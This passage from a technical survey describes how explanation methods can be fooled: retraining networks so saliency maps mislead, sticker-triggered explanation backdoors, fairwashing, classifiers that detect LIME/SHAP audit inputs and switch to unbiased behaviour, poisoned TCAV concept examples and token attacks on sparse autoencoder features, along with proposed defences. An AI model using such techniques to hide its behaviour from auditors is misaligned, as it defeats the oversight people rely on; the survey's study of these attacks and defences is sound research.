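where $h_i(w)$ is the map for image $i$ and $d$ is the number of values in it. Another version lowers the relevance of whichever pixels ranked highest in the original network, and a third moves each map's centre of mass. These resemble the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues, but those need a new search for every image. A retrained network gives misleading maps for images that the developer has never seen.

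Active fooling makes saliency maps wrong in a chosen way. Heo and colleagues made composite pictures of an African elephant and a fire engine. They trained the network to swap the maps for the two classes, so that the map for "elephant" would highlight the fire engine and vice versa. Ordinary training on ImageNet at the same time kept the network's predictions intact.

The table gives the share of test images on which each attack succeeded. The tests used 10,000 validation images for passive fooling and 200 composite images for active fooling. The LRP results are for a coarse version taken at a late layer, which was easier to fool than the pixel-level version.

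| Explanation method | Aim of the retraining | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Highlight the frame | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Grad-CAM | Suppress the top pixels | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Move the centre of mass | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Grad-CAM | Replace the elephant's map | 1.0% | 76.0% | 4.0% |
| Grad-CAM | Replace the fire engine's map | 70.0% | 87.5% | 0.0% |
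| LRP | Highlight the frame | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| LRP | Suppress the top pixels | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| LRP | Move the centre of mass | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| LRP | Replace the elephant's map | 94.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| LRP | Replace the fire engine's map | 95.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% |

Heo and colleagues set a separate success threshold for each aim, so the rows are not strictly comparable. For example, a map's centre of mass had to move by at least 10% of the image's diagonal. Swapping two maps was much harder than spoiling them, and on DenseNet121 swaps almost never met the threshold, although some of the pictures show a partial swap.

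The retrained networks lost about 2 percentage points of top-1 accuracy (how often the highest-scoring class is right) and about 1 point of top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the five highest). The top-1 losses ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 points. Heo and colleagues also tested which pixels the retrained networks relied on, and concluded that they were mostly the same as before.

Retraining a model to fool one explanation method sometimes fooled others too, depending on which method was targeted. An attack that retrained ResNet50 to move LRP's relevance to the image's frame also succeeded on 81.1% of plain gradient maps and 42.1% of Grad-CAM maps. When the attack targeted Grad-CAM instead, it succeeded on 0.8% of LRP maps and none of the gradient maps. An auditor who compares several methods may therefore notice that they disagree, unless the developer has trained against all of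 them.

SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, was harder to fool. Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10 points of top-5 accuracy to get convincingly wrong SmoothGrad maps from VGG19, and a regulator would probably notice that loss.

The manipulation was hard to detect or prevent by other means. Adding random noise to the weights to try to recover the true maps affected the original and retrained networks in much the same way. Training on adversarial images did not protect a network either. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) extends the method by training networks to produce class activation maps (the family that includes Grad-CAM) that highlight the edges of the image. It argues that such maps are vulnerable because they depend on the score of a single class, and proposes a map that uses the model's full decision.

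A developer can also limit the change to certain inputs. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes a network whose Grad-CAM maps look normal until a particular sticker appears in the image. The map then changes drastically, although the predicted class stays the same. In another variant, the trigger changes the prediction but leaves the map as it was. Testing such a network on ordinary images would reveal nothing wrong. When the survey appeared, no published defence clearly dealt with these backdoors.

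### Fairwashing

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. In the paper's version, a company leaves the model unchanged and searches for a short list of if-then rules that imitates the model's decisions but treats two groups more equally than the model does. The company then presents the list as an account of how the model works.

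Their search algorithm, LaundryML, looks for rule lists with a low value of

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{error} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

The error is the share of decisions on which the list and the model disagree, and $K$ is the number of rules. Unfairness is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions. On the census data, the model's unfairness between men and women was 0.13, but Aïvodji and colleagues found a rule list that agreed with 90.8% of the model's decisions and had an unfairness of only 0.058.

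A company can hide unfairness more easily when it explains a single decision than when it explains decisions about a whole group. For 2,634 women in the census data, the model gave the unfavourable prediction and treated men and women unequally in the neighbourhood of people similar to them. With $\beta = 0.9$, LaundryML found a rule list for each woman that reproduced her prediction and had zero unfairness in her neighbourhood. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) reports that Le Merrer and Trédan showed that a dishonest company can always invent such an explanation for a single decision. Customers could in principle catch the company by comparing many explanations, but Baniecki and Biecek report that this took impractically many queries in experiments.

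An auditor can avoid this trick by computing the explanation independently. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) shows why that is not enough if the company can alter the model.

### Directions that the data leave free

Suppose a model takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2 = 0$ in all real data. A model that computes $x_1$ and one that computes $x_1 + 5x_2$ then give the same score on every real example, so no accuracy test on real data can distinguish them. Their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$, so a gradient explanation gives $x_2$ no weight in the first model and most of the weight in the second.

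High-dimensional data leave far more room for this. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and real images are thought to lie on or near a data manifold with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Training fixes how the score changes along the manifold but hardly constrains how it changes in directions that leave the manifold, which are where most of the gradient's components point.

The theorem of Anders and colleagues makes this precise. Let the data manifold $S$ have $d$ dimensions and the space of all inputs $D$. For a score $g$ with a bounded gradient and any target explanation $h^t$, there is another score $\tilde g$ such that, for every $x$ in $S$,

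$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{D}\,\|h_{\tilde g}(x) - h^t(x)\|^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

where $h_{\tilde g}$ is the explanation of $\tilde g$, and all explanations are scaled so that no entry is larger than 0.5 in size. The two models have the same training, validation and test error. The theorem covers the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and a basic form of LRP.

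The proof for the gradient constructs $\tilde g$ as follows.

1. Near any point of the manifold, choose coordinates so that the first $d$ run along it and the other $D - d$ are zero everywhere on it.
2. Define a new score by adding one term for each direction that leaves the manifold:

$$F(x) = g(x_1, \dots, x_d) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} h^t_i(x_1, \dots, x_d)\; x_i$$

3. On the manifold the added terms are zero, so $F$ equals $g$. The slope of $F$ in direction $i$ is $h^t_i$, which is the value the attacker wants.
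4. A curved manifold needs many such patches. Blend them smoothly with weights that add up to one. All the patches have the same value on the manifold, so the blending changes neither the scores nor the slopes there.
5. The explanation now matches the target exactly in $D - d$ components. In each of the other $d$, the squared error is at most 1, so the average over all $D$ is at most $d/D$.

Anders and colleagues treated the manifold of MNIST's 784-pixel greyscale images as 30-dimensional. That puts the bound at about 0.04, where 1 is the worst possible error. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that a network of a given size can represent it or that training will find it.

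### A bank that hides its use of gender

Anders and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented bank that decides on loans by logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the applicant's features into a probability. The features are gender (1 for men and −1 for women), income, and tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The original weights are $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$, so gender dominates.

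Because of the fixed tax rate, $0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{tax}} = 0$ for every applicant. The bank can therefore add any multiple of $(0, 0.4, -1)$ to the weights without changing a single decision. Anders and colleagues add 1,000 times this vector. For a man with an income of 1 (in rescaled units), multiplying each weight by the feature's value gives these contributions:

| | Gender | Income | Tax | Total score |
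|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | |
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Original contributions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Altered weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | |
| Altered contributions | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | 1.0 |

Explanations are usually scaled so that their absolute values add up to one. On that scale, gender's share falls from 90% to about 0.1%, and the decision seems to depend on the applicant's finances.

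An alert auditor could still see through this disguise, because gender's contribution is 0.9 in both models and the two very large financial contributions cancel almost exactly. The disguise also works only for data that lie exactly on the manifold, since the altered model is extremely sensitive to any departure from the tax rule. If the same man had paid 0.39 in tax instead of 0.4, his score would jump from 1 to 11.

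### Any picture as the explanation

For image classifiers, nobody can write down the altered network directly, so Anders and colleagues trained it. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \|g(x_i) - \tilde g(x_i)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \|h_{\tilde g}(x_i) - h^t\|^2$$

over the training images. Dombrowski and colleagues had used the same two terms, but here the search changes the network's weights instead of the image. As the target, Anders and colleagues chose a picture of the number 42. Heo and colleagues had aimed at broad patterns or at swapping two classes, whereas this network shows the same arbitrary picture for every image.

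The method worked on MNIST, on the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST and on CIFAR-10. On new test images, the similarity between the explanations and the target was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Anders and colleagues report that accuracy changed by about 0.2%. Their detailed figures match this for MNIST and FashionMNIST, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 92.5% to between 91.5% and 92.1%, depending on the explanation method.

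One altered network fooled the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients all at once, so agreement between related methods is weak evidence that an explanation is right. The success with integrated gradients also limits the conclusion Heo and colleagues suggested from their SmoothGrad result, that methods which combine gradients from many points are much harder to fool. Integrated gradients combines gradients along a path, for example from a black image to a photograph. That path runs largely through inputs that occur in no dataset, and training also leaves the gradients there unconstrained.

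### Keeping only the directions that matter

If the manipulation is in the directions that leave the manifold, an auditor can discard those directions. Anders and colleagues propose projecting the explanation onto the tangent space, the flat surface that touches the manifold at the input. If the vectors $q_1, \dots, q_d$ have length 1, are at right angles to each other and span this surface, the projected explanation is

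$$\hat h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i\, q_i^\top h(x)$$

Two models that agree everywhere on the manifold also have the same slopes along it, so their projected gradients are identical. In the bank example, the projected weights are about $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$ for both the original and the altered model, and gender again has by far the largest weight.

The manifold is hard to find. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This doesn't work for CIFAR-10, where images are so far apart that an image's nearest neighbours often show something else, so they trained autoencoders and used the directions in which the reconstructed image can vary. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the same task for ImageNet as resource-intensive and challenging.

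The projected maps of the original and altered networks looked very similar. Anders and colleagues also tried to train a network to manipulate the projected explanations, but on FashionMNIST this worked considerably less well than the attack on ordinary explanations.

Projection also has drawbacks for the user. It removes information about how the network responds to inputs unlike the training data, and some of those inputs may turn up in use. It also makes the explanation depend on the auditor's estimate of the manifold, which requires representative data.

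Baniecki and Biecek describe a different kind of protection, a guarantee that no weights within specified limits produce a misleading explanation. A developer who retrains a network can move its weights outside those limits, where the guarantee does not apply.

### How LIME and SHAP work

An auditor who has no access to a model's internals can still use LIME or SHAP. Both explain one prediction by fitting a simple linear model $g$ to the model's answers for many altered copies of the input:

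$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,\big[f(x') - g(x')\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model under audit, $x'$ is an altered copy of the input $x$, $\pi_x(x')$ is the weight that copy gets in the fit, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ simple. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

LIME makes each copy by adding random noise to every feature separately, and it gives more weight to copies closer to the original. $\Omega$ is the number of features that $g$ uses.

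SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. Imagine revealing the input's features to the model one at a time, in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature appears. The values always add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average prediction for some background data. A model cannot usually process an input with missing features, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from the background data, typically the centres of a few clusters. There is no penalty $\Omega$, and a copy that keeps $s$ of the $M$ original features gets the weight

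$$\pi = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)}$$

With these weights, the coefficients of $g$ are the Shapley values.

Both methods create inputs that are unlikely to occur in reality, because they ignore how features depend on each other. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of house prices. To explain the prediction for a large house, SHAP keeps its size and fills in a price from the background data, which often produces a large house at a very low price. A classifier can learn to detect these unrealistic inputs.

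### A classifier with two sets of behaviour

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that takes advantage of this. It combines a biased classifier $f$ with an unbiased one, $\psi$, and a detector that chooses between them:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Real people get the biased decision, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure the behaviour of $\psi$. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compare this with the diesel emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only during official tests.

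The detector is easy to make. Slack and colleagues made altered copies of real records, the way LIME or SHAP does, and trained an ordinary classifier, a random forest with 100 trees, to tell the copies from the originals. The developer has to know roughly how the auditor's method creates its copies, but not when an audit will take place.

A small calculation shows how the bias disappears from the explanation. Suppose the biased classifier predicts 1 ("high risk") if the feature "race" is 1, and the unbiased classifier predicts 1 if a random bit $u$ is 1. Suppose also that a real defendant has race 1 and $u = 1$, the background values for both are 0, and the detector recognises all the altered copies.

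| Race | $u$ | Biased classifier | Combined classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real record) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the biased classifier, changing race from 0 to 1 always raises the prediction by 1, so the Shapley value is 1 for race and 0 for $u$. For the combined classifier, the same change has no effect, whether $u$ is 0 or 1. The Shapley value is then 0 for race and 1 for $u$, although race alone determined the defendant's result.

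### Results on court, crime and credit data

Slack and colleagues used three datasets. COMPAS has records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, and the biased classifier predicted high risk for every African American defendant and nobody else. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, and the biased classifier's prediction depended only on the white share of the population. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, and the prediction depended only on gender. The unbiased classifiers used decoy features: one or two random features in the first two datasets, and the size of the loan payments relative to income in German Credit.

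The first three columns of figures give the share of test cases in which the sensitive feature was no longer the most important one. The last two show how often the combined classifier agreed with the biased one on real cases.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement, LIME version | Agreement, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 100% | 91% |
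| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | – | 100% | 80% |

LIME failed almost completely. In one COMPAS case, its coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the 0.42 was assigned to the random feature instead. With two random features as decoys, LIME ranked those two highest for nearly every defendant.

SHAP was more resistant because Shapley values have to add up to the model's actual prediction minus the background average. When the biased and unbiased classifiers disagree about a real person, values that describe only the unbiased one add up to the wrong total, and SHAP may attribute some of the difference to race.

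Fooling SHAP also changed many of the decisions. Agreement with the biased classifier was 75% on the crime data. Since a random decoy would agree with that classifier about half the time by chance, this suggests that the detector mistook about half of the real communities for altered copies. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) repeated the attack and found much higher agreement on the crime data, 97% to 99%, so how many decisions change seems to depend on how well the detector is built.

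On COMPAS, Slack and colleagues measured how good the detector has to be for the attack to work, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that makes no mistakes. The attack on LIME began to work abruptly at an F1 score above 0.8. The attack on SHAP began to work at about 0.45, but race disappeared completely from its explanations only with a very accurate detector. A classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and one built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing the settings of either method made little difference.

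These classifiers were as biased as possible, and an auditor could have exposed them much more simply by counting the COMPAS predictions by race. Nearly all African American defendants were labeled high risk and nearly all others low risk. The attack keeps LIME and SHAP from revealing why a model makes its predictions, but someone who sees enough of those predictions can still find the pattern.

### Making the audit harder to detect

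Most replies to Slack and colleagues try to make the copies more realistic, so that the detector has more trouble telling them from real data. An early example is *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020), which generates LIME's samples with a neural network trained on the real data.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested three such generators, and let the attacker train the detector with the same generators. The best one used a random forest to learn which feature values occur together. With it, LIME ranked the sensitive feature first much more often on COMPAS and German Credit. SHAP also improved, but less. On the crime data, the generators did not help LIME much. Many of its features are population shares that have to add up to one, and a detector can probably detect violations of such rules more easily than a generator can avoid them.

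A poorly tuned generator made LIME easier to fool than before. The better samples also changed LIME's explanations considerably when there was no attack, while SHAP's stayed nearly the same. IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values directly by sampling, was fairly robust without any changes. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja conclude that inspectors should have a legal right to the training data of sensitive models, because a good generator depends on that data. They add that an inspector would need only a few cases where the deception fails to raise the alarm.

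Carmichael and Scheirer look for the deception itself. Their method compares the model's answer for each altered copy with its answers for similar real records. If $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to nearby records with the same answer and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to those with a different answer, the copy's score is

$$\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

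A low score means the model's answer differs from its answers to similar inputs. If low scores are much more common among the altered copies than among real records, the model is probably switching between two behaviours.

A single cut-off separated all the attacked models from all the unattacked ones. Any cut-off from 0.00 to 0.12 worked for SHAP, but for LIME it had to be between 0.11 and 0.12, because LIME's copies are so unrealistic that even unattacked models produce odd outputs for them. An auditor who had to choose the cut-off in advance could easily miss such a narrow range.

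Carmichael and Scheirer use the same scores to repair explanations. They discard copies with suspicious answers and generate new ones until they have enough. They measured how well the explanation matched the features that the classifier used. For LIME on COMPAS with one decoy, the attack lowered this measure from 0.31 to 0.23, and the repair raised it to 0.30.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods in *SHLIME*. After reproducing the COMPAS results, they multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, hoping to get both LIME's resistance to weak detectors and SHAP's gradual decline against strong ones. The combined score ranked race first in more than 80% of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which that share declined gradually.

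However, the product is zero whenever either factor is zero, so an attack that reduces LIME's value for race to zero also removes race from the combined score. Chauhan and colleagues used only detectors designed for LIME or SHAP alone. They acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a detector designed for SHLIME, which they did not build.

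## Can explanations in terms of human concepts be fooled too?

The attacks described so far changed either the input or the network. Explanations in terms of human concepts usually also depend on a set of examples, which an attacker can alter instead.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Of the older methods, it is the closest to an activation verbalizer, since it also starts from a network's activations and describes them in human terms. A saliency map can highlight a zebra's flank but can't show whether the stripes or something else there mattered, while TCAV gives a number for how much the concept "striped" mattered.

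### How TCAV works

To find out whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" score, a researcher takes these steps.

1. Collect a few dozen pictures of striped things (the positive examples) and a set of random pictures (the negative examples).
2. Run all of them through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations with a flat boundary.
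4. Take the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. This is the concept activation vector, $v_C$.
5. For each zebra picture $x$, calculate how fast the zebra score rises as the activation moves in that direction:

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation, and $h_k$ is the rest of the network, which turns the activation into a score for class $k$.

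6. Count the zebra pictures for which $S_C(x)$ is positive. Their share of all the zebra pictures is the TCAV score.

A score near 1 means moving towards "striped" almost always raises the zebra score, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. Any two sets of pictures produce some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new negative examples each time, and reject a concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

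Suppose each activation has only two numbers, which average $(1, 1)$ for the random pictures and $(4, 1)$ for the striped ones. A simple version of the method uses the difference between the two averages, $(3, 0)$, scaled to length 1, which gives $(1, 0)$. If the gradient of the zebra score is $(2, -1)$, the sensitivity is 2, so stripes count in favour of "zebra".

### Altering the examples of a concept

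Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, describe the positive examples as a single point of failure. An altered photograph affects only its own explanation, but researchers share and reuse sets of concept examples, so one altered set can distort many explanations. (An NLA also depends on examples, the guessed descriptions of its warm start.)

Their attack makes a small change $\delta$ to each positive example, so that its activation moves as close as possible to a chosen point $\mu$:

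$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255}\ \|f(x+\delta) - \mu\|$$

To make a relevant concept look irrelevant, the attack sets $\mu$ to the average activation of 1,000 unrelated pictures. In the two-number example, it might move the striped average from $(4, 1)$ to $(1.2, 1.4)$. The difference from the random pictures is then $(0.2, 0.4)$, which is perpendicular to the gradient $(2, -1)$. The sensitivity falls from 2 to 0, so stripes no longer seem to matter.

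Brown and Kvinge tested this on InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, with 40 striped pictures and 70 separate sets of 50 random pictures. They changed no pixel value by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, the same limit Ghorbani and colleagues used for saliency maps. Their score was the average sensitivity instead of the share of positive values. The table gives the results for "striped" and "zebra" at four layers. The last column covers attacks aimed at seven different layers.

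| Layer | Original examples | With random noise | After an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.19 to 0.35 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.18 to 0.44 |

Attacks targeting any one layer substantially lowered the score at every layer, so an attacker does not need to know which layer the auditor will examine. Repeating the test with new negative examples does not help, because every run includes the altered positive examples. The size of the effect varied with the class, concept and layer. For the concept "scaly" and the class "green snake", for example, the score dropped only marginally at one layer but much further at the next.

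Brown and Kvinge conclude from the noise results that concept methods are brittle even when nobody attacks them. The evidence for TCAV is mixed, since noise had a large effect at only one of the four layers.

An attacker can also make an irrelevant concept look important. Brown and Kvinge altered pictures of corgis until their activations resembled those of honeycomb textures. TCAV then gave "corgi" a higher score for the class "honeycomb" at every layer they examined. The same thing happened with pictures of dumbbells and of bubbly textures.

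The altered examples also misled a second method. Faceted feature visualization, which Goh and colleagues introduced in 2021, generates a picture that shows what a neuron responds to. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the method uses a concept vector to steer the picture towards one of them. It searches for the image $x$ that maximises

$$f_i(x) + v_C\cdot\big(f(x)\odot\nabla f_i(x)\big)$$

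where $f_i(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Brown and Kvinge measured the difference between sets of generated pictures with a version of the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares how another network represents them. Two runs with different, unaltered striped examples were 0.26 apart. Pictures made from attacked examples were 1.39 and 1.34 away from those two runs. The attack had not been designed for this method, but both methods fit the same kind of linear classifier to the examples.

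The attack also carried over to other networks. Brown and Kvinge used striped examples altered for InceptionV1 to explain the compact classifier MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer. The score for "zebra" fell significantly at all three layers they tested in MobileNetV2 and at four of five in the transformer. An attacker may therefore not need access to the network under audit.

Kim and colleagues suggested checking a concept vector by generating a picture that activates it as strongly as possible. In a small test of this check, the pictures for attacked vectors had unnatural colours but still resembled the original concept. An auditor who looked only for stripes would probably have accepted them.

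### The negative examples

Brown and Kvinge altered only the positive examples, but Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept activation vectors* that the negative examples matter too. They show that several ways of computing a concept vector give nearly the same direction, which is the difference between the average activations for the positive and negative examples. The negative average therefore influences the vector as much as the positive one, although researchers choose negative examples rather arbitrarily.

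In the two-number example, suppose the researcher uses images of pure noise as negatives and their activations average $(4, -2)$. The difference from the striped average is now $(0, 3)$, and the sensitivity is −1. Stripes now appear to count against "zebra", even though the striped pictures have not changed. Schnoor and colleagues illustrate the worst case on a CIFAR-10 classifier by searching for a concept vector that pushes the sensitivities of several classes towards chosen signs. They do not report how often such an attack would succeed.

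Ordinary variation in the negative examples is easier to control. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, text and tables. The TCAV score can still vary however large $N$ is, because it counts only the signs of the pictures' sensitivities, and a sensitivity near zero can change sign from run to run. Averaging the scores from several runs reduces this variation.

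More random examples do not help a researcher choose which layer or which example pictures to use. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier findings that the vector for one concept can vary with both of these, and with where the concept appears in the picture.

### Attempts to make concept vectors more robust

Before Brown and Kvinge published their attack, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) tried to make concept vectors more reliable in *Adversarial TCAV*. They slightly altered each positive and negative example in the direction that made the network more confident of its prediction. This tends to move the two sets further apart, which makes the boundary between them clearer. They then averaged the vectors from several linear classifiers.

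They tested the vectors by using them to retrieve pictures. With "fins" as the concept, the ordinary vector found 18% of the shark pictures in the test set for VGG16, and the new one found 77%. With "tail" as the concept, the ordinary vector found between 18% and 86% of the cat pictures, depending on the random examples. The new method reduced the standard deviation of that share from 21 to 6 percentage points.

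Soni and colleagues also tested their method against adversarial images, but they altered the test images, not the examples that define the concept. Their results therefore don't show whether the method would withstand Brown and Kvinge's attack.

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tests its method against that attack. The method computes a concept vector at every layer, compresses the vectors to a common length, trains them to resemble each other and fuses them into one. A decoder then converts the fused vector back into a version for each layer. The attack altered examples of "dotted" so that the concept would look as important to the class "zebra" as "striped" does. It targeted one layer of GoogleNet, also called InceptionV1.

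| Method | Attacked layer, before | Attacked layer, after | Average of all layers, before | Average of all layers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GCAV | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The average rose by 61.77% for TCAV and by 42.63% for GCAV. GCAV's advantage is clearer in the absolute values. After the attack, a TCAV user would conclude that dots strongly support "zebra", while a GCAV user would see a score close to the neutral 0.5.

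This result covers only one concept, one class and one network. The attack was designed for ordinary TCAV, and He and colleagues did not test one designed for the fused vector. They also present GCAV's more even scores across layers as an advantage, but its training directly penalises differences between layers, so the scores would become more even whether or not the network used the concept equally at each layer.

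### Concepts that a network learns without examples

Researchers who study language models often use a method that does not require anyone to choose the concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a very large set:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

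The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature. To label a feature, researchers usually show a language model some texts on which the feature was active and ask for a short description. A verbalizer writes a new description for every activation, whereas an SAE selects from a fixed list of labels.

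In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much an SAE's active features change when an attacker replaces or adds a single token. They used SAEs for three open language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In their main results, for Gemma2-9B, only about 20% to 30% of the most active features were still among the most active after the attack. Replacing or adding a single token could also nearly double the overlap between a text's active features and those of an unrelated text. Attempts to switch off particular features succeeded about 90% of the time, and the researchers also switched off several features with clear, consistent labels.

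Li and colleagues checked whether the language model's own activations had changed as much. They trained simple classifiers to detect one property in the activations, such as whether a prompt was harmful. The attacks raised the classifiers' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that the fragility lies mainly in the SAE. But each classifier detected only one broad property, so it could have missed finer changes. Some texts were also only 5 to 10 tokens long, so a new token could change their meaning.

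Replacing one word with a synonym not chosen to cause harm left 66% to 73% of the top features in place. None of the few individual features that Li and colleagues tracked switched on or off. An auditor who relies on the strongest features is therefore fairly safe from harmless rewording, but not from an attacker.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why some features disappear when a text is paraphrased. Many SAEs keep only the $k$ features with the highest scores, so a feature just above the cut-off can drop out after a tiny change, much as a pixel can drop out of the top 1,000 in a saliency map. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cut-off dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

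The problem mostly affects rare features, which are the ones that larger SAEs are supposed to add. When Huang and colleagues made the SAE four times as wide and also raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature survived a paraphrase fell from 0.650 to 0.585. For common features it fell only from 0.998 to 0.956. Separate tests showed that the increase in $k$ was responsible, making the reconstruction more accurate but the rare features less stable.

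They then trained the SAE to keep active features above the cut-off when the wording changes. For GPT-2, this raised the survival rate of rare features on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555. It helped slightly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the rate was already 0.929, but not on Gemma-2-9B.

A feature can also fail to activate on texts that closely match its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. Of 1,347 features that scored well on a standard test of interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges could not distinguish 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples, so the failures were not due to poorly matched texts.

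Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Unlike Huang and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found that features were more reliable in SAEs that keep more of them active. But Tian and colleagues excluded rare features, for which Huang and colleagues found the largest decline.

Some features depend on the random starting point of the SAE's training. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across training runs with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$ and almost none with $k = 256$. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features that do not recur across runs often respond to punctuation or word fragments and score worse on automatic tests of their labels.

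A stable feature can still have the wrong label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on reasoning texts. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated tokens into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of these features, so those features seem to respond to words that often accompany reasoning. Ma and colleagues also found other texts without reasoning that activated the remaining features, and paraphrases of reasoning that switched them off.

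Other features are more robust to paraphrasing. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) selected features for five personality traits and repeated the selection test after a language model paraphrased all 500 pairs of texts for each trait. All five features still passed. The feature for conscientiousness was active on 349 texts that showed the trait and on 20 that did not. The feature for openness separated the texts much less clearly, as it was active on 208 that showed the trait and on 113 that did not. A feature can pass this test while missing many individual texts, so it may be reliable for comparing large groups of texts but not for deciding what a model represents in a single case.

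## If the explanation changes and the prediction does not, is the explanation wrong?

Researchers often treat a changed explanation as evidence against the method that produced it. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model makes the same prediction in two cases.
2. If the predictions are the same, the model reached them in the same way.
3. If the model reached them in the same way, a faithful explanation is the same in both cases.
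4. The two explanations differ.
5. Therefore, at least one of them is unfaithful.

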